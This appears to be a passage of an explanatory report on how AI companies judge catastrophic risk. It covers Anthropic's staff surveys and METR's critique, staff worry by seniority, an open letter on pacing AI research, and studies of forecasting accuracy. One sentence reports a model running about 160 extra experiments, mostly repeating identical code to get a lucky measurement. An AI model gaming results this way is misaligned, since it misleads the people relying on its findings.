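METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but largely because of evidence from outside the Risk Report. The public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of science, and METR had evaluated the model itself. With only the Risk Report to go on, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic did not have months of public use to draw on when it released the model in February, so the later evidence supports the company's conclusion but doesn't show that the company had good enough grounds for it at the time.

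Two of METR's objections would apply even to a perfect survey on this question. One is that AI could speed up research dangerously without replacing researchers entirely. If models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people chose only the overall direction, progress could accelerate enormously. The other is that Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, such as biology, without justifying that assumption. METR thought the assumption was probably right but wanted evidence.

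For future surveys, METR proposed:

- an option close to "very low", such as a chance below 1%, or a box where respondents can enter any percentage
- more respondents, with a description of what access they had to the model and for how long
- neutral wording
- other evidence alongside the survey, such as how efficiently the company's algorithms use computing power and how much it spends on AI research

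These changes would produce better answers, but the company would still have to decide whether to collect them anonymously and how to combine them.

Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review under the terms of the pilot, but it let METR publish without redactions, even though METR criticized the company's main evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI under agreements that gave the companies no right to approve publication.

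### Can staff tell how much AI helps them?

Letting respondents enter a percentage helps only if they are calibrated, meaning that events they call 20% likely, for example, happen about one time in five. People's estimates of their own speed can be badly off in a similar way.

METR had already studied this problem in a 2025 randomized trial with experienced open-source developers. Chance determined when a developer could use AI, so researchers could measure its effect directly instead of relying on what the developer believed. METR cited this work as a reason to doubt that staff give calibrated answers about how AI affects their work. It was especially skeptical of judgments about how much more a model could do with better tools when the respondent had barely used that model. Anthropic's main survey question required that kind of judgment.

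The productivity estimates in the Opus 4.6 survey should also be read with caution because they varied widely. They ranged from a 30% gain to a 700% gain (8 times as productive), with a median of 100% (twice as productive). Some of the spread may reflect real differences between jobs, but respondents may also have understood "productive" differently.

A larger poll, described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, produced an even higher figure. In March 2026, the company asked 130 employees from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic found large gains plausible but expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. The Decoder reported that Anthropic pointed to recent research by METR.

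Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published by an AI safety research group, shows how much depends on what the respondents meant. If staff really got as much from AI as they would from working at four times their normal speed in everything, including meetings and thinking, AI research should speed up considerably. It would not become four times as fast, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. Redwood Research estimates the effect with this formula:

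speed of AI research = (speed of staff)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

If staff work four times as fast and computing power stays the same, research goes about 2.15 times as fast (4^0.55). Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of AI progress to research and one third to larger training runs, which do not speed up. Overall progress is therefore about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3), close to the doubling that Anthropic treats as a danger threshold.

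Redwood Research doubts the premise and guesses that AI made Anthropic's staff work about 1.55 times as fast, which by its formula makes overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic said that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it saw, but under Redwood Research's formula, staff would need to work only about 5.3 times as fast. Redwood Research acknowledges that the formula's exponents are uncertain, but a fourfold gain could mean that the doubling threshold is close or that it is far away.

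These errors don't all bias the results in the same direction. Staff who overestimate how much AI helps them would tend to overstate a model's abilities, which makes their answer of "unlikely" more reassuring, but the wording and follow-up in the Opus 4.6 survey would tend to make abilities look smaller. Nobody has measured which effect was larger.

Organizations also disagree about whom to ask. METR wanted a larger sample, and Anthropic hopes to hear from a wider range of staff. Redwood Research would rather hear from employees who understand exactly what the question means and have thought about forecasting, even if they are unrepresentative. Redwood's approach seems better for estimating how close AI is to speeding up its own development, because a hundred people who interpret the question differently can produce a median that looks precise but means very little. A wide sample is more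 useful for finding out which jobs the model can already do.

Redwood Research would ideally have a third party run the surveys. An outside group can reach many more people than the 16 Anthropic surveyed. METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers between February and April 2026, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. But it asked how they used AI tools at work, not whether a particular model was dangerous.

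### How Anthropic's surveys have changed

Anthropic included an "Internal model use survey" alongside automated tests in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. It also surveyed staff separately that year about AI use in general. When it assessed Opus 4.6, the company relied more on staff answers than it had for Opus 4.

| Survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI use at work, 2025 | Engineers and researchers | Claude used in 60% of their work, with a 50% gain in productivity |
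| Opus 4.6 as a replacement, February 2026 | 16 technical staff | At first 5 said likely or already possible; after follow-up 15 put the chance below 50% and 1 had not directly answered |
| Output with Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130 research staff | Median estimate of 4 times as much output |
| Mythos Preview as a replacement, April 2026 | 18 participants | 1 said it was already possible; 4 saw a 50% chance within three months |

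In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic published the first answers and did not question the respondents again. This makes the count more transparent, since readers can see what people said before any follow-up. But Anthropic still discounted the worried answers because it suspected that clarifying conversations would have lowered the numbers, "as they did in the last model release". If that earlier, one-sided follow-up pushed the count too low, using it to discount the new answers would repeat the error.

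If the one and the four were different people, 5 of 18 respondents (28%) gave a worried answer about Mythos Preview, compared with 31% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was considerably more capable, so one would expect a larger share of worried answers. But the samples were small and made up of different people, so the difference may be mostly chance. That is a reason not to use such a survey to track how close models are getting to a threshold.

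The threshold had also changed. Under the policy then in force, it was whether a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic still asked the 18 about replacing one entry-level researcher. A "no" helps rule out the first part of the threshold, since a model that cannot replace one junior researcher cannot replace the whole research staff. It is weaker evidence about the second part because, as METR pointed out, AI could speed up research without replacing anyone.

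Anthropic no longer treated the survey as its main evidence. It concluded that Mythos Preview fell short mainly because staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them. The company described this as a qualitative judgment by the Responsible Scaling Officer, based on talking with employees and watching how research was going. It acknowledged that the basis for this judgment is hard to make clear to outsiders.

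Anthropic published examples of the model's mistakes. In one, a user found four factual errors in a tutorial the model had written, even after asking it twice to check its facts. In another, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, most of them repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement. Such examples are easier to assess than a bare "unlikely". But Anthropic selected them to illustrate the model's limitations, and they don't show how often it makes such mistakes.

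The new approach has a drawback for people who disagree. The published survey results show that 1 of 18 respondents thought Mythos Preview could already replace a junior researcher. An officer forming an overall impression might give that view great weight or none, and an employee who never speaks to the officer has no obvious way to influence that impression. However, the officer can ask people to explain themselves and notice when they mean different things, which is hard to do with a fixed-answer form.

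In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model was no more capable than Mythos Preview. By August, according to a Benzinga report reposted by Webull, Anthropic found that AI had made its research significantly faster but did not yet believe it was twice as fast. The company had become less confident in that assessment because its most concrete tests were becoming saturated. It raised its rating of the risk from automated research from "very low" in February to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also reported that the company saw signs that its models' ability to do research was accelerating.

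It is unclear whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind asks its staff comparable questions. Anthropic's surveys have drawn detailed criticism partly because the company published the results and shared the questions with METR, so the criticism doesn't show that other developers collect staff judgments any better.

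## Are senior people at AI companies less worried than junior ones?

Senior people at Anthropic may well be more worried than junior ones, contrary to the common assumption, although nobody seems to have published a measurement from any AI company. In September 2026 Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. He added, "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6 can't settle the question because the company did not publish the respondents' seniority.

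### What Marks, Coxon and Hubinger said

Marks was responding to Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned from Anthropic on September 8 after four months there and an earlier job at OpenAI. Coxon wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". In the posts quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he also said that many executives and senior researchers "express fear privately" but choose sensible-sounding words for the press.

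Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human intentions, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

These are insiders' impressions and personal estimates. Marks wrote in a personal capacity and gave no figures, and someone who leads a safety team probably knows more worried people than someone who runs a sales team. He wrote about AI developers in general but works at only one. Coxon, who had worked at two, thought they differed. *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) reports him saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the risks but felt locked in a race.

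Some journalists complained that Coxon offered no evidence of specific wrongdoing. That is a fair criticism of him as a whistleblower, but it matters less here because he was reporting what senior people believe. However, he didn't name them, so nobody can ask them to confirm his account.

Hubinger's estimate is high even for an AI researcher. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Those asked about the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, within 100 years gave a median of 5%. Hubinger puts the chance at more than twice that within 10 years. However, his rank may have nothing to do with the difference, since he is a safety specialist and gave his estimate three years later, after rapid progress in AI.

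The published estimates can't be compared by rank either, because they cover different outcomes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). That is higher than Hubinger's 10% for everyone dying, but things could go really badly without everyone dying, so the two might agree completely.

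### Who signed the Pacing the Frontier letter

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, warning that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that research, but did not ask any company to slow down yet.

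Amodei signed the letter, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, also signed. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, were not on the launch-day list. Their absence is poor evidence that they were unconcerned, since TIME reported that both had signed a 2023 statement calling the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority.

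The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, preserved the list as it stood on July 28, with 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. Sorting the named ones by the highest position in their listed titles gives this count:

| Listed position | Signatories | Share of those named |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, chief scientist or similar officer, co-founder, vice president | 14 | 1.6% |
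| Head, director, deputy or divisional security chief | 9 | 1.0% |
| Manager or team lead | 24 | 2.8% |
| No title, or none that shows a management role | 820 | 94.6% |

Product, program and project managers are in the last row because they often manage work rather than people. The count of 47 managers and executives is almost certainly too low. Nicholas Joseph is listed as "Member of Technical Staff", but he says in his comment on the letter that he leads Anthropic's pretraining, the first stage of training a model. Marks has no title listed. The anonymous signatories could hold any rank.

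Even a perfect count would not show whether senior people were more willing to sign, because that depends on their share of the workforce. The 47 make up 5.4% of the named signatories. If managers and executives are also 5.4% of the workforce, they signed at the same rate as everyone else, but if they are 15%, they signed at about a third of everyone else's rate.

Anthropic's founders are the exception, because there are so few of them. At least five signed, including Amodei, which must be a far larger share than among the staff as a whole. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quoted Andrew Trask's estimates of that share on launch day:

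- Anthropic: 546 of 5,567 employees, or 9.8%
- OpenAI: 350 of 10,473, or 3.3%
- Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind: 199 of 10,219, or 1.9%

The employee totals come from LinkedIn and may be quite inaccurate. A month later, Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's workforce at "more than 2,500". If that figure is close to the true number, about 22% of the company had signed. thezvi also thought the organizers had focused on asking well-known people, which may partly explain the founders' high rate.

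Signatures are also a poor measure of how much risk the signers expect. One Anthropic employee who signed did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, while another called building AI smarter than humans without international governance "insane and suicidal". Marks said the letter expressed how badly many staff want to slow down, but Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that many signatories he had talked to did not want a pause (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers*).

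The comments fit Coxon's remark about how executives phrase things. Only 4 of the 14 people in the top row left a comment, and none of the four said they were afraid. Zhao wrote of "unprecedented social and safety risks", and Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, wrote that deliberate pacing might never be necessary. Among the other commenters, an OpenAI researcher was "quite afraid" of every path without a negotiated slowdown soon, and an Anthropic researcher was "quite scared" of the pace. The comments alone don't show that worry falls with rank, because executives may just write more carefully.

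### Why the 2024 Right to Warn letter looked different

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. That is 46%, compared with 24% for Pacing the Frontier, though the percentage is very rough with only 13 signers.

Right to Warn asked the companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks and, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. Signing it meant criticizing an employer. Pacing the Frontier instead made its request to the government, and an Anthropic employee who signed it was agreeing with her chief executive.

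Pacing the Frontier shows that some very senior people share a concern with some of their staff. It can't show how many junior employees are more worried than their bosses, because it gave them no way to say so.

### What surveys of researchers can add

No survey appears to compare the risk estimates of AI company staff by rank. The nearest thing is *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of researchers who work on language and AI. It analyzed 327 responses, 41% from professors and senior managers, 23% from junior professionals and 33% from PhD students. Overall, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

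They then looked for links between people's backgrounds and their answers. Seniority was not among the ten strongest links, the weakest of which had a correlation of 0.19 (0 means no link and 1 a perfect one), so any link between seniority and fear of catastrophe was weak at most. But 73% of the respondents worked in universities, where senior people are professors who have no models to release, and the survey predates ChatGPT.

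A respondent's workplace and knowledge of the subject may matter more than rank. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and found that academics were more skeptical than company researchers that AI could improve itself explosively. The interviews could not show much about rank, because all 11 current and former employees of leading AI companies who took part were research scientists. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were the least concerned about catastrophe.

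Familiarity with AI safety could produce the pattern Marks described. Anthropic's senior people may have spent more years thinking about the subject than its recent hires, which would tend to make them more worried even if promotion had no effect on anyone's views. Worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

### How worried leaders can still go ahead

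If executives are as worried as Marks says, they may keep building because, like Owen, they have a higher risk tolerance than their staff. People can expect great benefits and still fear disaster. In the 2023 survey, nearly half of the researchers who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

Another explanation requires no unusual tolerance for risk. Marks wrote that developers continue partly because they believe less responsible rivals would otherwise build the technology less safely or abuse it. Suppose Owen expects these chances of catastrophe:

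| What happens | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All companies slow down together | 4% |
| All companies keep racing | 10% |
| Owen's company stops alone | 15% |

Owen's limit is 5%, so he finds the race unacceptable. But he thinks stopping while others continue would be worse, so he keeps going while asking the government to help everyone slow down. An executive who reasons this way can consistently sign Pacing the Frontier and approve the next training run.

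The argument depends on the last row. If Owen's company is one reason its rivals hurry, they might slow down if it stopped, and the chance of catastrophe might fall to 8%. In that case, he should stop even if nobody follows. Coxon was skeptical of this part of the reasoning. He told Axios there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help justify pushing ahead. He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he expected the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners.

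How far someone can take this argument depends on their rank. Owen can claim that his company's whole strategy makes the world safer, while Ruth can claim only that her own tests reduce the danger a little. Marks gave a reason like Ruth's for staying, saying he hopes his safety research makes the worst outcomes less likely.

Leaders have a financial reason to find the 15% convincing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Amodei is on track to become one of the richest people in the world once Anthropic goes public, though he has repeatedly pledged to give away 80% of his wealth. Junior employees have a stake too, since their shares begin to vest after six months. Coxon left two months short of that, so he had no Anthropic shares, although he still held some in OpenAI. Critics have argued that talk of extinction is a way to advertise the power of a company's products. If so, financial stakes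 could lead executives to exaggerate their fear in public as easily as to hide it.

### Who joins, who gets promoted and who leaves

Senior people can be more worried than junior ones because they joined earlier. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described OpenAI as a nonprofit founded out of fear that AI threatens humanity's existence. People who joined a company because they were worried about AI are likely to be its longest-serving staff when it grows, and many will be in charge.

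A hypothetical company starts with 100 people, 80 of whom joined because they feared AI. It then hires 900 more, 30% of whom joined for that reason. It picks 50 managers without regard to their views, 40 from the original group and 10 from the later hires. On average, 35 of the 50 managers (70%) will be worried, compared with 315 of the other 950 employees (33%). Promotion made nobody more worried, and the difference will shrink as later hires move up.

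The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (July 2025) noted that Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discussed extreme risks in interviews, while leaders at its parent company, Google, did not. This is weak evidence against the idea that higher rank itself produces worry, because Google's leaders may be worried without saying so in interviews.

Anthropic also tries to select for people who would put safety before money. Axios reported that some candidates had to say how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. One applicant wrote that they had admitted they would be unhappy, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". Amodei has reportedly questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, as one would expect if later hires were less worried than the founders.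 But the interview question tests what people would sacrifice, not how likely they think a disaster is. Some candidates also pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching, where they can presumably learn what to say.

Resignations also change the comparison. If 30 of 100 junior employees are very worried and half of those 30 leave, the share falls from 30% to about 18% (15 of 85). The executives will then look more worried than the juniors, though nobody has changed their mind. If worried leaders leave instead, the leaders who remain will look less worried. Coxon was a recent hire, but Mrinank Sharma had led Anthropic's safeguards research before he left in February with his own warning about the dangers facing humanity, as Hajdari reported in *'A gamble with our lives'*.

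Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman recount that OpenAI employees who were concerned about its approach to safety left to start Anthropic. OpenAI therefore lost some of its worried employees, and Anthropic had them at the top, which may partly explain why Coxon found the two companies so different.

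## Do people of higher rank judge risks more accurately?

Nobody seems to have tested whether senior people at AI companies estimate risks more accurately than junior ones, and research from other fields gives little reason to assume they do. Most of that research measures traits that tend to go with rank, such as years of experience or subject knowledge. Experience slightly improved the forecasts of Canadian intelligence analysts, but it made no difference among the political experts the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied. Specialists have predicted AI progress better than skilled generalists, but virologists were the furthest off when asked how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory.

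Only risk estimates can be accurate or inaccurate. If Ruth puts the chance of serious harm at 2% and Owen puts it at 0.1%, events could in principle show who was closer, but they could not show whether the highest acceptable chance of harm is 1% or 5%.

### How to score a forecast

The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

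Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone with no information who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so a forecaster with a higher average does worse than that. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.

One forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because events given a sensible 90% chance still fail to happen one time in ten. Over many forecasts, the average score reflects both calibration and a separate skill, discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't.

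Suppose Ruth and Owen each forecast whether ten models will cause an incident, and two of them do:

| | Ruth | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the two models that caused an incident | 90% | 20% |
| Forecast for the eight that did not | 40% | 20% |
| Calibration error | 0.13 | 0 |
| Discrimination | 0.16 | 0 |
| Average Brier score | 0.13 | 0.16 |

Owen said 20% for every model and two in ten caused an incident, so he is perfectly calibrated. Ruth is badly calibrated, because she gave 40% to eight models that all turned out fine, but she still has the better score and her forecasts are much more useful. Once Owen notices the pattern, he can treat her 40% as close to zero. Nobody could tell from his forecasts which two models to hold back.

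The rows of the table fit together like this:

average Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

Uncertainty is the score a person would get by always giving the true overall rate. Here that is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

### Does experience help?

In the 1980s, Tetlock was puzzled to notice that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going and what would happen next (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). They couldn't all be right, so their reputations didn't guarantee accuracy.

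Tetlock checked experts' forecasts against events. As Mandel and Barnes (2014) summarize in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, his experts beat undergraduates, but they were overconfident and did far worse than the better statistical models. More experienced experts were no more accurate than less experienced ones.

Mandel and Barnes got a different result when they studied 15 analysts in a Canadian government intelligence unit. The analysts had made 1,514 probability forecasts between 2005 and 2011. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war within six months. Experts from outside the unit recorded what happened. The average Brier score was 0.074 (0.240 for uncertainty plus 0.016 for calibration error, minus 0.182 for discrimination). The forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20%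 for the best forecasters in Tetlock's study.

Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from events that wouldn't. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, a senior analyst's forecasts would have rated the first as more likely about 95% of the time, and a junior analyst's about 91%. Experience had no detectable effect on how over- or underconfident they were.

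"Senior" here generally meant more than four years as an analyst in the unit, not a management job, so the result bears on whether Ruth would forecast better after five years of testing models. It doesn't show that Owen forecasts better than Ruth. Only seven analysts counted as senior, and two of them had started the study as juniors, so one or two gifted people could account for much of the difference. Accuracy also differed more between easier and harder questions than between senior and junior analysts, and the main comparison did not adjust for who got the easier questions. Managers also reviewed the forecasts, so some of the credit belongs to them.

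### Why analysts and officials made opposite mistakes

The Canadian analysts were underconfident, meaning that events they called likely happened more often than they predicted. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes found the same underconfidence in a later set of 2,013 forecasts.

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 national security officials at four military colleges and found that they were overconfident. Each official estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. When they were 90% sure, they were right only 57% of the time. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.280, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% to everything, which scores 0.250. The statements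 they considered more likely were true more often, so they had some relevant knowledge, but their overconfidence cancelled out its benefit.

The officials were experienced. Officers who reach the rank of colonel normally have to complete a degree at a college of this kind. Yet the officials were about as overconfident as 775 people recruited online who took the same survey as one group of them. Friedman has found similar overconfidence among undergraduates and financial professionals, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025). He did not break down the officials' results by rank, so colonels may have done better or worse than the people above and below them.

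The two studies measured very different kinds of judgment. Friedman's participants gave quick answers to questions they had not chosen. The Canadian analysts wrote about regions they knew well, chose what to predict and had time to consult colleagues. Mandel and Barnes also think accountability made the analysts careful, since they had to defend their forecasts to managers and skeptical readers.

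If accountability does improve forecasts, higher rank could make them worse, because people mostly have to justify their estimates to someone above them. Ruth has to defend her 2% estimate to Owen, who may never have to defend his 0.1% to her.

The studies also support opposite corrections. Mandel and Barnes improved the Canadian forecasts by making them more extreme, changing 75% to 90% and 10% to zero. But when Friedman's officials gave a statement a 10% chance, it was true 32% of the time. An executive who reads "10%" in a tester's note could therefore justify treating it as almost nothing or as nearly a third, depending on which group the tester resembles. A company can find out which group its testers resemble only by scoring their forecasts. Mandel and Barnes warn other organizations to study their own forecasts before copying the correction. Even then, it would be reckless to round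 a 10% chance of catastrophe down to zero because doing so had improved the average score on ordinary questions.

Friedman found a quick way to reduce overconfidence. Some officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier groups had been too sure of themselves. They averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who had not read this (lower scores are better), and almost all of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers.

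He also found that the wording of a question affected officials' answers. He asked some officials for the chance that a statement was true and others for the chance that its opposite was true. The two averages should have added up to 100%, but they came to 110%. If the same thing happens at an AI company, asking testers for the chance that a model is safe will produce a more reassuring answer than asking for the chance that it is dangerous.

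Replacing numbers with words did not help. Statements that officials called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time, and statements they gave a "remote chance" were true 12% of the time. That is a reason to be cautious about phrases such as "very unlikely" in a company's risk assessment, although people put far more thought into those assessments than into a survey answer.

### Can outsiders beat the insiders?

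The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead, recruited more than 2,000 people to forecast world politics and identified a small group of unusually accurate "superforecasters". A widely repeated claim is that they beat American intelligence analysts by about 30%, even though the analysts had secret information. If that is right, people can forecast well without an official position or secret information, and such information may help less than insiders suppose.

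The claim is disputed because the comparison used a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies, where analysts traded on their forecasts, and nobody knows how well that market represented the agencies' best judgment. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) found the market more accurate than the agencies' written reports. But the reports expressed probabilities in words, so readers had to convert them into numbers, which could have introduced errors the analysts hadn't made.

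A published reply, *Too soon to tell* (2019), raised two further problems. The market may have attracted analysts who enjoy numerical forecasting and are better at it, and the people writing reports were under much more pressure to justify themselves. The dispute is about forecasting methods and the people who choose them, so it doesn't settle whether a head of department forecasts better than her analysts.

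### Who has been right about AI?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 specialists and superforecasters. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the outcomes of 38 questions were known. On AI, both groups had expected slower progress, but the specialists were less wrong. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

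| Achievement | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Over all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The specialists lost their advantage partly because they were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid change in their own field, so their forecasts are more accurate when the field moves fast.

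The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put the chance of one in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but according to the study, OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

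The forecasts of AI's ability were therefore much too slow, but that doesn't mean the estimates of danger were too low. A laboratory trial soon showed how far apart the two can be. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt the main steps of making a virus, using a harmless stand-in. Chance decided who could use AI as well as the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked three groups beforehand what share of the participants would succeed:

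| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists, median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters, median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters, median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The other 30 forecasters were biosecurity experts, whose medians fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. All three groups expected AI to help more than it did, and the virologists were furthest off. Their forecast of 40% would have meant about 31 successes among the 77 people with AI, but only four succeeded.

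The forecaster groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The trial was also imprecise. Four people succeeded with AI and five without it, so Hong and colleagues could not rule out that AI more than doubles a beginner's chance of success. People with AI tended to get further through the individual steps. The result applies to models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have come out since.

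Even so, the virologists' error shows that someone can know a subject well and still misjudge a risk that depends on it. They knew how to do the experiments, but the question was how well a beginner could do them without a teacher. Ruth could make a similar mistake. She knows what her agent did in 600 trials, but she needs to know more than that to predict what customers or attackers will do with it.

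*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts by AI company leaders, AI experts, superforecasters and the general public with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public greatly underestimated progress, and AI experts underestimated it somewhat less. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months generally took six to 18 months.

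This is the best evidence in favor of senior leaders' judgment, but it compares them with outsiders who had not seen the companies' unreleased models. Many of the leaders' employees had seen those models, and nobody has scored the employees' forecasts. The questions were also about AI's abilities rather than the harm it might cause, and most depended on how fast AI would improve, so someone who always predicts rapid progress would have done well without special insight.

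A fairer test would need precise forecasts from people at different ranks on the same questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collects such forecasts each month from 339 experts in industry, academia and elsewhere. If the panel recorded each member's rank, it could eventually compare executives with researchers.

### Would Owen's experience make him more accurate?

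Owen knows what the live monitoring catches, hears from the security team, and has seen how customers used earlier models. If the monitoring would stop most misuse of stolen passwords, Ruth's 2% could be too high even though she read her logs correctly. Owen has also had more chances to learn from his mistakes. Mandel and Barnes note that weather forecasters and bridge players are very well calibrated, and both find out quickly and often whether they were right.

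Owen's feedback is much worse than a weather forecaster's. If Ruth is right that each of his six launches had a 2% chance of causing serious harm, the chance that all six would go well was 0.98⁶, or about 89%. If Owen is right that the risk was only 0.1% each time, it was about 99%. Six launches without serious harm are therefore only weak evidence for his estimate over hers, but they may well have made him more confident.

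Someone who decides whether to release a model can't always learn whether he judged its risks correctly. If he holds the model back, he won't find out whether it would have done harm. If he releases it with extra monitoring and nothing happens, he can't easily tell whether the model was safe or the monitoring worked. Mandel and Barnes describe a similar problem among doctors, who are unlikely to question a forecast if the patient recovers.

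His earlier decisions may also affect how he reads new evidence. If he approved the agent's predecessor, accepting Ruth's finding might mean admitting that he had missed the same fault. Friedman cites earlier work by Tetlock in which experts took full credit for judgments that looked wise afterwards and explained away their failures. Someone who does that can gain decades of experience without becoming more accurate.

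Senior people may also use less careful methods. Friedman thinks the most senior national security officials would very rarely work through the structured techniques their analysts use. He cites George W. Bush's administration, whose leaders assumed the US military could easily stabilize Iraq and made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading.

Ruth has biases too. Her job is to find dangers, and a finding that delays a launch makes two weeks of work look worthwhile. She may also have spent so long with the four bad transcripts that the other 596 seem less important. She and Owen have equal reason to question each other's estimates, including how she got from four stolen passwords to a 2% chance of serious harm and how he got to 0.1%.

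### Do good forecasters also judge catastrophes well?

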